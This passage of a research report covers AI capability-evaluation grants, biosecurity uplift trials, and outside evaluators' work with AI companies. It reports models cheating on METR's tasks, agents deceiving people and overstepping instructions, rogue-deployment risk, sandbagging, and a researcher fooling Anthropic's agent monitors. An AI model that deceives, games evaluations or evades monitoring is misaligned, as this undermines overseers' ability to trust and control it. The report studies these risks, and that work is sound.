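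At least part of the benchmark was useful only briefly. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* lists a two-year award made in March 2024. That September, with eighteen months of the grant left, o1-preview came close to the experts on the protocol questions. When the governments tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories they used.

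A saturated benchmark is still informative, because how fast scores rose gave Open Philanthropy the advance notice it wanted. But a high score on LAB-Bench was never likely to persuade a sceptic that a model could help make a weapon.

Percy Liang's group at Stanford built Cybench from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves the break-in worked. Scoring is simple because the agent either produces the right text or doesn't. Many of the challenges take several steps, and the hardest take people days to solve, so Cybench met the call's demand for consequential tasks better than LAB-Bench did.

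Cybench's weakness is that it uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the designer plants a flaw, so there is always one to find. An attacker who could cause a catastrophe would more likely need to find zero-days, flaws in real software that its makers don't know about. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made the same criticism in its second call, which described Cybench as a test of a precursor skill. Even if an agent solved every challenge in Cybench, we wouldn't know how much harm it could do to a well-defended target. Harder challenges of the same type would delay saturation but wouldn't fix this.

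### Why there was a second call

The 2025 call, drafted mostly by Catherine Brewer with Alex Lawsen, opened by saying that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play." The role Brewer and Lawsen had in mind was to trigger if-then commitments and similar rules, which are only as good as the measurements behind them. They thought the benchmarks were too easy and too narrow, that the science behind them was immature, and that outside evaluators had too little access to models and would probably get less as companies tightened security.

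The call invited work on each of these problems. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the post that launched it, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and set a deadline of April 1, 2025. The minimum was lower and the maximum higher than in 2023, and the deadline was new.

For benchmarks, Open Philanthropy now accepted only tests that bear on a global catastrophe, which it explained as harm on the scale of billions of lives at risk. In 2023 the corresponding figure had been thousands of deaths, alongside the effects on jobs. It listed the abilities it most wanted tested:

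- doing AI research, which could speed up AI faster than society can adapt
- mastering unfamiliar, hostile environments, which an AI system that had escaped control would have to do
- undermining human oversight, for instance by scheming or persuasion
- cyber-offence across a whole attack, with scores set against what particular kinds of attacker can do.

Biology is missing from this list, even though it received the largest traceable grant under the 2023 call. Applicants could still propose a biological test if they described how the ability would lead to catastrophe. The foundation also argued that AI research could stand in for research in biology, chemistry and weapons. AI systems will probably get good at AI research first, because experiments give quick feedback, need little physical work and leave plenty of data to learn from. An agent's skill there would then be an early sign of similar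 ability in other sciences. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether automating a wet lab would come one year or ten years after automating AI research.

Open Philanthropy also changed its criteria. Tasks that took an ordinary expert a few hours were no longer enough, and it now wanted tasks that challenge the best people in the world and take days or longer. The continuous scale, one of the three main criteria in 2023, became a bonus, and resistance to saturation replaced it. The foundation cited rising scores to explain why. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, first came out, the best models solved under 2%, and OpenAI's o3 had since reached 25%. (The call noted that OpenAI ran this test itself and had access to the problems.) On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 56% to 87.7% with o3, compared with 69.7% for experts. Making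 tasks harder has since done little more than delay saturation. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, had declared that tier saturated.

The move from consequential work to named hazards looks smaller in the grants than in the wording of the calls, because about 76% of the 2023 call's traceable grant money had already gone to hacking, AI research and biology. Under the 2025 rules, the foundation would probably have turned down the software-engineering, office-work and data-science grants, and perhaps the Center for Open Science grant too. Together, these make up 23% of the table.

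The rest of the call was about evaluation in general. Some questions were about how much a model improves after its main training, when developers fine-tune it (train it further on selected examples) or give it better tools. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, which the call cites, found that fine-tuning raised GPT-4's score by 26 percentage points, while changes to the agent software made no statistically significant difference. If gains of that size are common, a company could test a model, find it safe and then make it dangerous without training a new one. Open Philanthropy asked which improvements should trigger a fresh test. It also asked whether a developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing. It suggested paying bounties to outsiders who beat the scores that companies report, which would show how hard the companies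 had tried.

A company guarding its model from thieves also has good reason to deny evaluators access. Brewer and Lawsen hoped for tests that reveal nothing except the result. One method is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a calculation gave a certain answer without showing the data that went into it. Another is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. These tools could let an evaluator run a secret test on a secret model. According to the call, this would take significant breakthroughs, and nobody knew what it would cost for the largest models.

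Open Philanthropy seems to have had more trouble attracting strong proposals on the science of evaluation and on access than on benchmarks. A week before the deadline, a staff member wrote that the foundation had many strong proposals for benchmarks but that easy opportunities remained in the other two areas.

Two grants, totaling $5.3 million, can be traced to the 2025 call. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3.39 million over three years, from June 2025, for Dawn Song to test models across the full "kill chain" of a cyberattack, from scouting a target to doing the damage. The project fits the call closely, but it runs until mid-2028, which is slow compared with the two months that LAB-Bench's protocol questions lasted. The other grant, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, gives Hashimoto $1.92 million over two years to measure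 models' abilities in ways that are less distorted by their style and size.

Neither grant is for access to models. The call may well have funded others, and some evaluation work was funded elsewhere. When Open Philanthropy closed the call in mid-April 2025, it directed late applicants to its general call on AI governance. Good Ventures lists a $680,000 grant under that general call to Daniel Kang, to study what benchmarks actually measure. Kang also had a grant for work on hacking from the 2023 call.

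Alex Leader, one of the leads on the New York University grant, tried to raise between $2.85 million and $3.85 million on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, to build a test of complete cyberattacks. *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation* called the test the first of its kind, although Song's project at Berkeley had much the same aim and had been funded for half a year. Five weeks before the February 2026 deadline, Leader's page showed no money raised.

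### Did the grants speed up what they measured?

In 2024 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a donor worried about powerful agents was helping to pay for them, because at least two of the grants had gone to professors who build agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who received the $1.05 million for Princeton, had written that he wanted to create autonomous systems that learn from experience. Graham Neubig, who received $547,452 for Carnegie Mellon, had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source software engineer called OpenDevin.

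A benchmark can speed up AI even when the grant is spent as intended. Researchers improve what they can measure, so any developer can use a good test of office work to decide which changes to keep. High scores can also attract investors. Cotra had made both points before the launch, and said she expected this work to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer. She thought the benefits outweighed that, because better measurements would convince people of the danger if it was real, and would make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

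She also checked whether others agreed, because a funder acting alone can do harm that most of its peers would have warned against, simply by being the most optimistic of them. In September 2023 she asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on catastrophic risk from AI whether the calls would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if everyone who didn't reply had been opposed, a slim majority of the 47 would still have been in favour.

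The result is weaker than it looks because Cotra had asked people to ignore opportunity cost, or what else the money and her time could have done. One respondent who was firmly in favour still thought there was about a 50% chance that she had something better to do. Another had no idea whether the calls would help. He worried that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding to dangerous abilities once they were found. A third was mildly in favour, provided the money went to small experiments rather than large training runs for agents.

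Open Philanthropy responded by ruling out proposals whose main purpose was to build a better agent. Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, told applicants at the webinar that he expected most of the effort in each project to go into measurement. According to the webinar slides, some benchmarks could stay private. That would limit the harm, but a test that few people can see won't do much to help sceptics and worriers agree.

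Measuring what agents can do is hard to separate from building better ones. Each grantee had to report how at least one agent did on the new tasks, and a clumsy agent makes a model look safer than it is. A careful evaluator therefore has to build or borrow a good agent, and building one is work that an agent company would also do.

One forum commenter thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a description, since some of that work is helpful and some very harmful. He said a funder can easily check whether a professor has delivered a benchmark, which makes it harder to spend the money on something else. He also expected a new benchmark mostly to replace some other target that developers would have aimed at. Yet he was mildly sceptical of the grants, because projects like these often end up underwhelming and the sums seemed high to him at first sight. The person who had raised the objection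 noted that Epoch AI was then offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a maths benchmark. Another commenter valued the grants for drawing academics into AI safety, a general benefit, though the grants were meant to measure something specific. He judged that $1.5 million would be poor value if it brought in one new researcher within a year, and excellent value if it brought in ten.

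The two professors' grants come to $1.6 million, or 8% of the total in the table, and nothing in the grant descriptions suggests that the money paid for OpenDevin. FutureHouse is a better example for the critics, because it received nearly twice as much as the two professors together and Open Philanthropy describes its mission as building semi-autonomous AIs that do scientific research. But its benchmark did measure something that worried Open Philanthropy. The objection is strongest for the grants on software engineering and office work, where the link to a catastrophe is weak and the commercial interest is strong. The 2025 call's narrower criteria mostly excluded such grants.

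The open calls also put AI research at the top of the list of abilities to measure, although models with that ability could speed up AI development. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for guidance on how to keep developers from treating dangerous abilities as targets. It also noted that AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at AI research. If so, an outside benchmark probably does little to speed up progress, and its value lies in showing people outside the companies how good the models have become at this work.

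## What did the AI-biosecurity money find out?

Experts outscored AI models on LAB-Bench's questions about faulty lab protocols for only about two months. In 2025, models beat specialists on a harder virology test. That left open whether beginners could use the models' knowledge, and two research groups published studies of this in February 2026. In one, beginners answered biology questions far better with AI models than without them. In the other, done in a real laboratory, AI made no clear difference to how many beginners finished the work.

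### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It has 322 questions, illustrated with original micrographs and photographs, about problems that come up in virus research. Each question comes with a set of statements, and test-takers must select every true one and no false ones.

Virologists set the human baseline by answering questions from their own areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study in which beginners took the same test. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and TIME reported a score of 37.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When o3 was compared with each virologist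 on questions in that person's specialty, it did better than 94% of them, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the results.

The experts averaged only 22%, in large part because one wrong judgement loses the whole question. If a question has seven statements and the judgements are independent, someone who is right about each statement 81% of the time would get the full question right about 23% of the time. At 89% per statement, the figure would be 44%. So a model can double the experts' score with a fairly modest advantage on each judgement.

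The ban on consulting colleagues also made the experts look weaker, since a virologist who is stuck would normally ask someone. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts does on the test when working together (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, Open Philanthropy, 2025).

The test's main weakness was that it came out too late to rule out the danger, because publicly released models had surpassed the experts many months before the researchers could confirm it. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who helped write the test, told TIME that the results made him a "little nervous" because almost anyone could now consult an AI virologist. But nobody had yet shown what an untrained person could do with its advice.

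### Whose money was it?

The Virology Capabilities Test was a product of the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023 with both company and philanthropic money. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the contributors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, and puts the initial total at over $10 million. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million and lists Schmidt Sciences, Schmidt's foundation, in place of Schmidt himself.

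Neither document nor the fund's web page lists how much any contributor gave, so the public record doesn't show how much of the fund is philanthropic. Donors could have paid for a small fraction of the virology test or most of it.

The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, an average of about $330,000 each, and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round, in November 2025. At most $2.8 million of the $12 million is left, before subtracting running costs. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced its own closure. The companies' industry body has managed the fund directly since then.

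The fund also paid Nemesys Insights to build a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The benchmark was complete by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. It was then awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous, and the annual report that December still listed it as forthcoming. The virology test, by contrast, is open to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

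### Taking the question into a laboratory

Luca Righetti argued in 2024 that evaluators needed a realistic trial, with and without AI help, to show that a model was dangerous. He has since joined METR and was a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the largest public trial of this kind so far. Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. They advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication.

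Active Site recruited 153 people who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant lab work. Most were undergraduates and about half were in biological sciences, so they were not representative of the public. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the newest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI but none in how to do the experiments.

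Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, together stood in for making a virus from scratch. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Active Site had registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

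Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

Only nine participants finished, too few for this comparison to show much. Active Site acknowledged in its summary that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The team had expected far more to finish, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled a beginner's odds of finishing.

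There were some hints of a benefit on individual tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five, with the largest gap in growing cells (69% against 55%, P = 0.059). It also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was statistically significant, but that comparison excludes dropouts, who may have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of these were reached by more people with AI than without. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who stalls early also misses every later step.

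The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. On this estimate, AI probably helps a little, may make no difference or hinder slightly, and almost certainly doesn't triple the success rate. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Several other versions of the model gave similar pooled results.

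Part of the difficulty was that the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, where the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells, and neither did people who uploaded more pictures, so poor use of AI may not explain the results, even though 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to look at.

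The participants' conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways, because Active Site provided a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one project. Their conditions were harder in other ways, because they could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks.

### What people had expected

Before the trial's results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues published the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Most of those asked overestimated how well the beginners would do, both with AI and without it.

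| Who predicted | Finishers with internet only | Finishers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's own planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their predictions were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, though 17 people is too small a group to say much about the profession. Active Site's planners were as optimistic about AI as the virologists were, so they ran a trial that was too small for the success rates they got.

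The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved much closer together. That change can't all be attributed to the trial, because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions by then, and people tend to drift towards the group's average.

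Parry and colleagues also asked what results from a future trial would change forecasters' minds. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. So the forecasters thought such a result would matter, but they saw a lack of lab skills as only one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak.

### Beginners at a screen

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on the second study. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding problems, and most did a single problem under one of the two conditions.

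Beginners with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. Accuracy somewhat more than tripled, from about 5% to over 17%. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate is based on a ratio of odds, not of percentages.

The beginners even outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The table lists these scores beside the laboratory success rates, but the two measure different things.

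| Measure | Beginners with AI | Beginners with internet only | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core lab tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | not tested |
| Growing cells (Active Site) | 69% | 55% | not tested |
| Producing a harmless virus (Active Site) | 18% | 12% | not tested |
| Assembling DNA (Active Site) | 16% | 18% | not tested |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
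| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| Long-form virology problem (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4% | 58.2% | not tested |

The written results come from only ten people, who each answered a great many questions, so the results reflect those ten more than beginners in general. Some of the 57 participants also had previous experience of testing AI models. The one exception to the pattern was the long-form virology problem, where both groups received the key scientific paper and the advantage of having AI disappeared. That suggests much of the help lay in finding the right source, although mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result harder to interpret.

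Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence that the safeguards fail, because the figure includes everyone who gave no sign of difficulty, even those who may never have asked for anything a model would refuse.

### Why both results can be true

The beginners in the two studies were doing different tasks. Newer models don't explain the difference in results, because both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

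Zhang and colleagues found that on written tests, models working alone usually beat beginners who had the same models to help them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while beginners with AI scored 25.3%. Beginners would often have done better by copying the model's answer. Copying is not enough in a laboratory, where a person has to carry out the work and notice when something has gone wrong.

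In a written question, an expert has also already spotted the problem, described it in the right terms and left out what doesn't matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad reply. This fits the results of their trial, but they couldn't test it separately.

The lab trial also required success at three tasks in a row, and a modest improvement in each could easily go undetected with nine finishers. The pooled estimate of 1.4 is compatible with AI being useful in a laboratory, but not with the full gain on the computer tasks carrying over. Accuracy on those tasks more than tripled, while even the top of the range for the lab tasks is 2.62.

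A donor who had funded only the written tests would have concluded that AI had removed much of the barrier to dangerous biology by mid-2025, while one who had funded only the trial might have concluded that AI was little help. The data don't support either conclusion.

### What each answer cost, and how long it lasted

The trial cost $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, according to a METR post by one of the trial's organisers. The LAB-Bench figure matches Open Philanthropy's whole grant to FutureHouse, so it probably overstates the benchmark's cost. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and the virology test about $1,200 per question.

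Comparing these totals favours the trial too much, because a benchmark costs little to rerun on each new model, while a trial needs new people each time. According to the METR post, however, a biology benchmark was mainly useful for showing that models did worse than experts, and models now pass most benchmarks within months. The costs are closer when measured per year of useful life. The post adds that money was not the main obstacle. The trial took four people more than a year, and few teams can run one.

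The trial's results also became outdated quickly. Four frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 when it launched in August, with about two weeks left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, they could cite safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, models that none of their participants had used. There was still no direct evidence on whether the models then on sale could help a beginner.

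The success rate without AI should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on any model. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what a beginner could do with the internet alone, and later trials can now be compared with a measured rate. That rate comes from only five successes among 76 people, though, so by the usual calculation the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

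The METR post proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the cheap benchmarks that companies use in between are still informative. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million, about 6% of what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025. The plan relies on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. A company can do that when people can use a model only through its developer, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights.

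Repeating the trial at the same size would also be likely to detect only a large effect. With the same kind of statistical test and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, about 50 people per group are enough to distinguish a 25% success rate from a 5% one, but distinguishing 13% from 6.6% takes about 350 per group. A trial that size would cost nearly $9 million at the first trial's cost per person, although a bigger trial would probably cost less per person. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If those forecasts are right, a trial of 153 people would probably find no statistically significant effect for years, even if AI was gradually making beginners more capable.

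### Are beginners the right people to test?

The argument for testing beginners is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a virus if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but the expected number among its 200,000 biology PhDs would be 0.2. On these invented figures, AI that makes beginners capable adds far more potential attackers than AI that makes experts slightly better. Beginners are also easier to study. People with almost no lab experience are fairly similar, so dividing them at random produces comparable groups.

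Critics of this focus reply that an expert's attempt is much more likely to succeed than a beginner's. On the same figures, experts are the greater danger if each is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner, which is quite possible while beginners' chances are close to zero. Past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with science degrees, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence scientist carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

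The critics' stronger argument is about timing. Trained people can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, so they should benefit from a new model first. If companies wait for beginners to succeed in a trial before adding safeguards, people with some training may already have had dangerous help for a long time. Hong and colleagues' explanation for their result supports this, since they think beginners struggled partly because they couldn't judge what the models told them. They found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI when growing cells, but nobody in the trial had much experience.

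The critics are probably right that the danger will come first from trained people, but the advocates of testing beginners have the better case on how large it could eventually become. A donor who wants early warning should therefore pay for trials with trained people, which nobody seems to have run on any scale in a real laboratory. According to the METR post, such trials are needed but are harder to run than trials with beginners, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research could be dangerous enough to need closer supervision.

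Experts also differ far more than beginners do, so two randomly assigned groups might not be comparable. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this for their ten written-test participants. But it is hard to find two equally difficult laboratory tasks, and a person may learn something from one that helps with the other.

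By October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial and that the method could extend to PhD students. It has invited funders to get in touch.

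## Have AI companies used the evaluators, and did it change what they did?

AI companies give outside evaluators much more access than they did in 2023 and publish many of the results. It is harder to show that the results have changed the companies' decisions.

A company can use an evaluator's work at three levels. It can let the evaluator test a model or look at internal records. It can cite the findings, usually in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. Or it can act on the findings by delaying a release, retraining the model or adding a safeguard. Companies often announce the first two, so there are many examples. The best cases on record of the third involve a company retraining a model or revising a report. Nobody appears to have documented a company cancelling a release because of an outside evaluator's test.

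### METR's early tests and the policies that followed

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, on 12 of them. The other three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba and had no company involvement.

The first entry covers the 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Some people took these for audits, but METR later explained that they were informal pilots or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements left METR with no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. The tests were a limited case of uptake at the first level.

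Staff at Anthropic and METR each saw the other side as the obstacle to deeper evaluations. An Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that no outside group could yet perform a real audit. Someone at METR thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger problem than METR's capacity or expertise. Later events mostly support METR's view, since it did far deeper work soon after companies began sharing more, though by then it also had more staff.

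METR had more effect on written policy than on any model release in those years. METR says it prototyped the approach of scaling safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it, which are the if-then commitments that Karnofsky helped to develop. Companies that adopt these policies are acting on an evaluator's idea, which goes further than citing a test result.

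In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Karnofsky had written in 2024 that early commitments might contain an escape clause for this situation. The new policy relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. These reports give evaluators detailed arguments to check, but a bad result is now less likely to oblige the company to stop.

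### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's most quoted result is the growth in models' time horizons. It estimates these by timing skilled people on software tasks and running models on the same tasks. METR's *Why donate?* says the horizons doubled about every seven months over six years and calls the research central to forecasts of when AI will transform the economy and society. Companies also quote the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a faster recent rate of one doubling roughly every four months.

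In 2026 the strongest models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In November 2025 METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was under three hours. By May 2026 its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating caused a separate problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and how it scored the runs where it found some. This made the number that outsiders could most easily understand hard to measure. METR's access, however, had improved a great deal since 2023. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire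 about risk, but its communications and legal staff still had to approve the published post.

### Assessing companies instead of models

In late 2025 METR began to change what it assessed. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would periodically assess whole companies and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Tests at the time of release miss the months in which a company may already be using a powerful model internally.

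The best-documented case of access across the industry is an assessment METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026, the first of its kind. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about what its models could do and how its staff used and monitored AI.

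METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against a serious effort to find them and shut them down. It expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

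METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities. The agents were weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

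A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the plan almost at once if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models plan in a chain of thought that the company can read, so METR judged that this kind of sabotage would be very hard for them.

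The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public knowing, even if it did so because it disliked its private report. Companies could also redact whatever they liked, and METR flagged a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said that its need for good relations with companies had affected these choices.

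### Checking Anthropic's own safety arguments

The clearest record of a company responding to an evaluator's criticism comes from Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR drafts of a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that its own models would work against it. METR asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review (METR, 2025). METR agreed with the final risk assessment.

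In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. Anthropic did act, but it revised the report without changing the conclusion that the model was safe enough.

METR was much more critical in its May review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey on how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticized the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could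 speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

METR later revised the review to take account of changes, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reached the same verdict, that the safety argument didn't hold up. The review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and the company had already moved on to a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview.

That dispute became more important in November, when METR published an 11-week assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on its capability index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration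 to AI.

Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is one of the weakest figures, because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's own randomised trial had found that experienced programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

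The public version of the August report presented the speedup as large but below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, almost at the threshold of two.

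Judging by their public comments, METR staff largely agreed that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Ajeya Cotra, expressing this view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Karnofsky and METR designed if-then commitments for cases like this, where measurements show that a company has reached a threshold it set for itself. METR's finding about the July models came nearly four months late, which is a long time if progress has doubled in speed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the heavy redactions, saying that details of what caused the speedup would help others go faster. He also promised that within weeks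 Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy, and announce new safety measures. If those measures are substantial, this will be the best example so far of a company acting on an outside evaluation, though Anthropic's staff had reached similar conclusions themselves.

### The Hugging Face investigation

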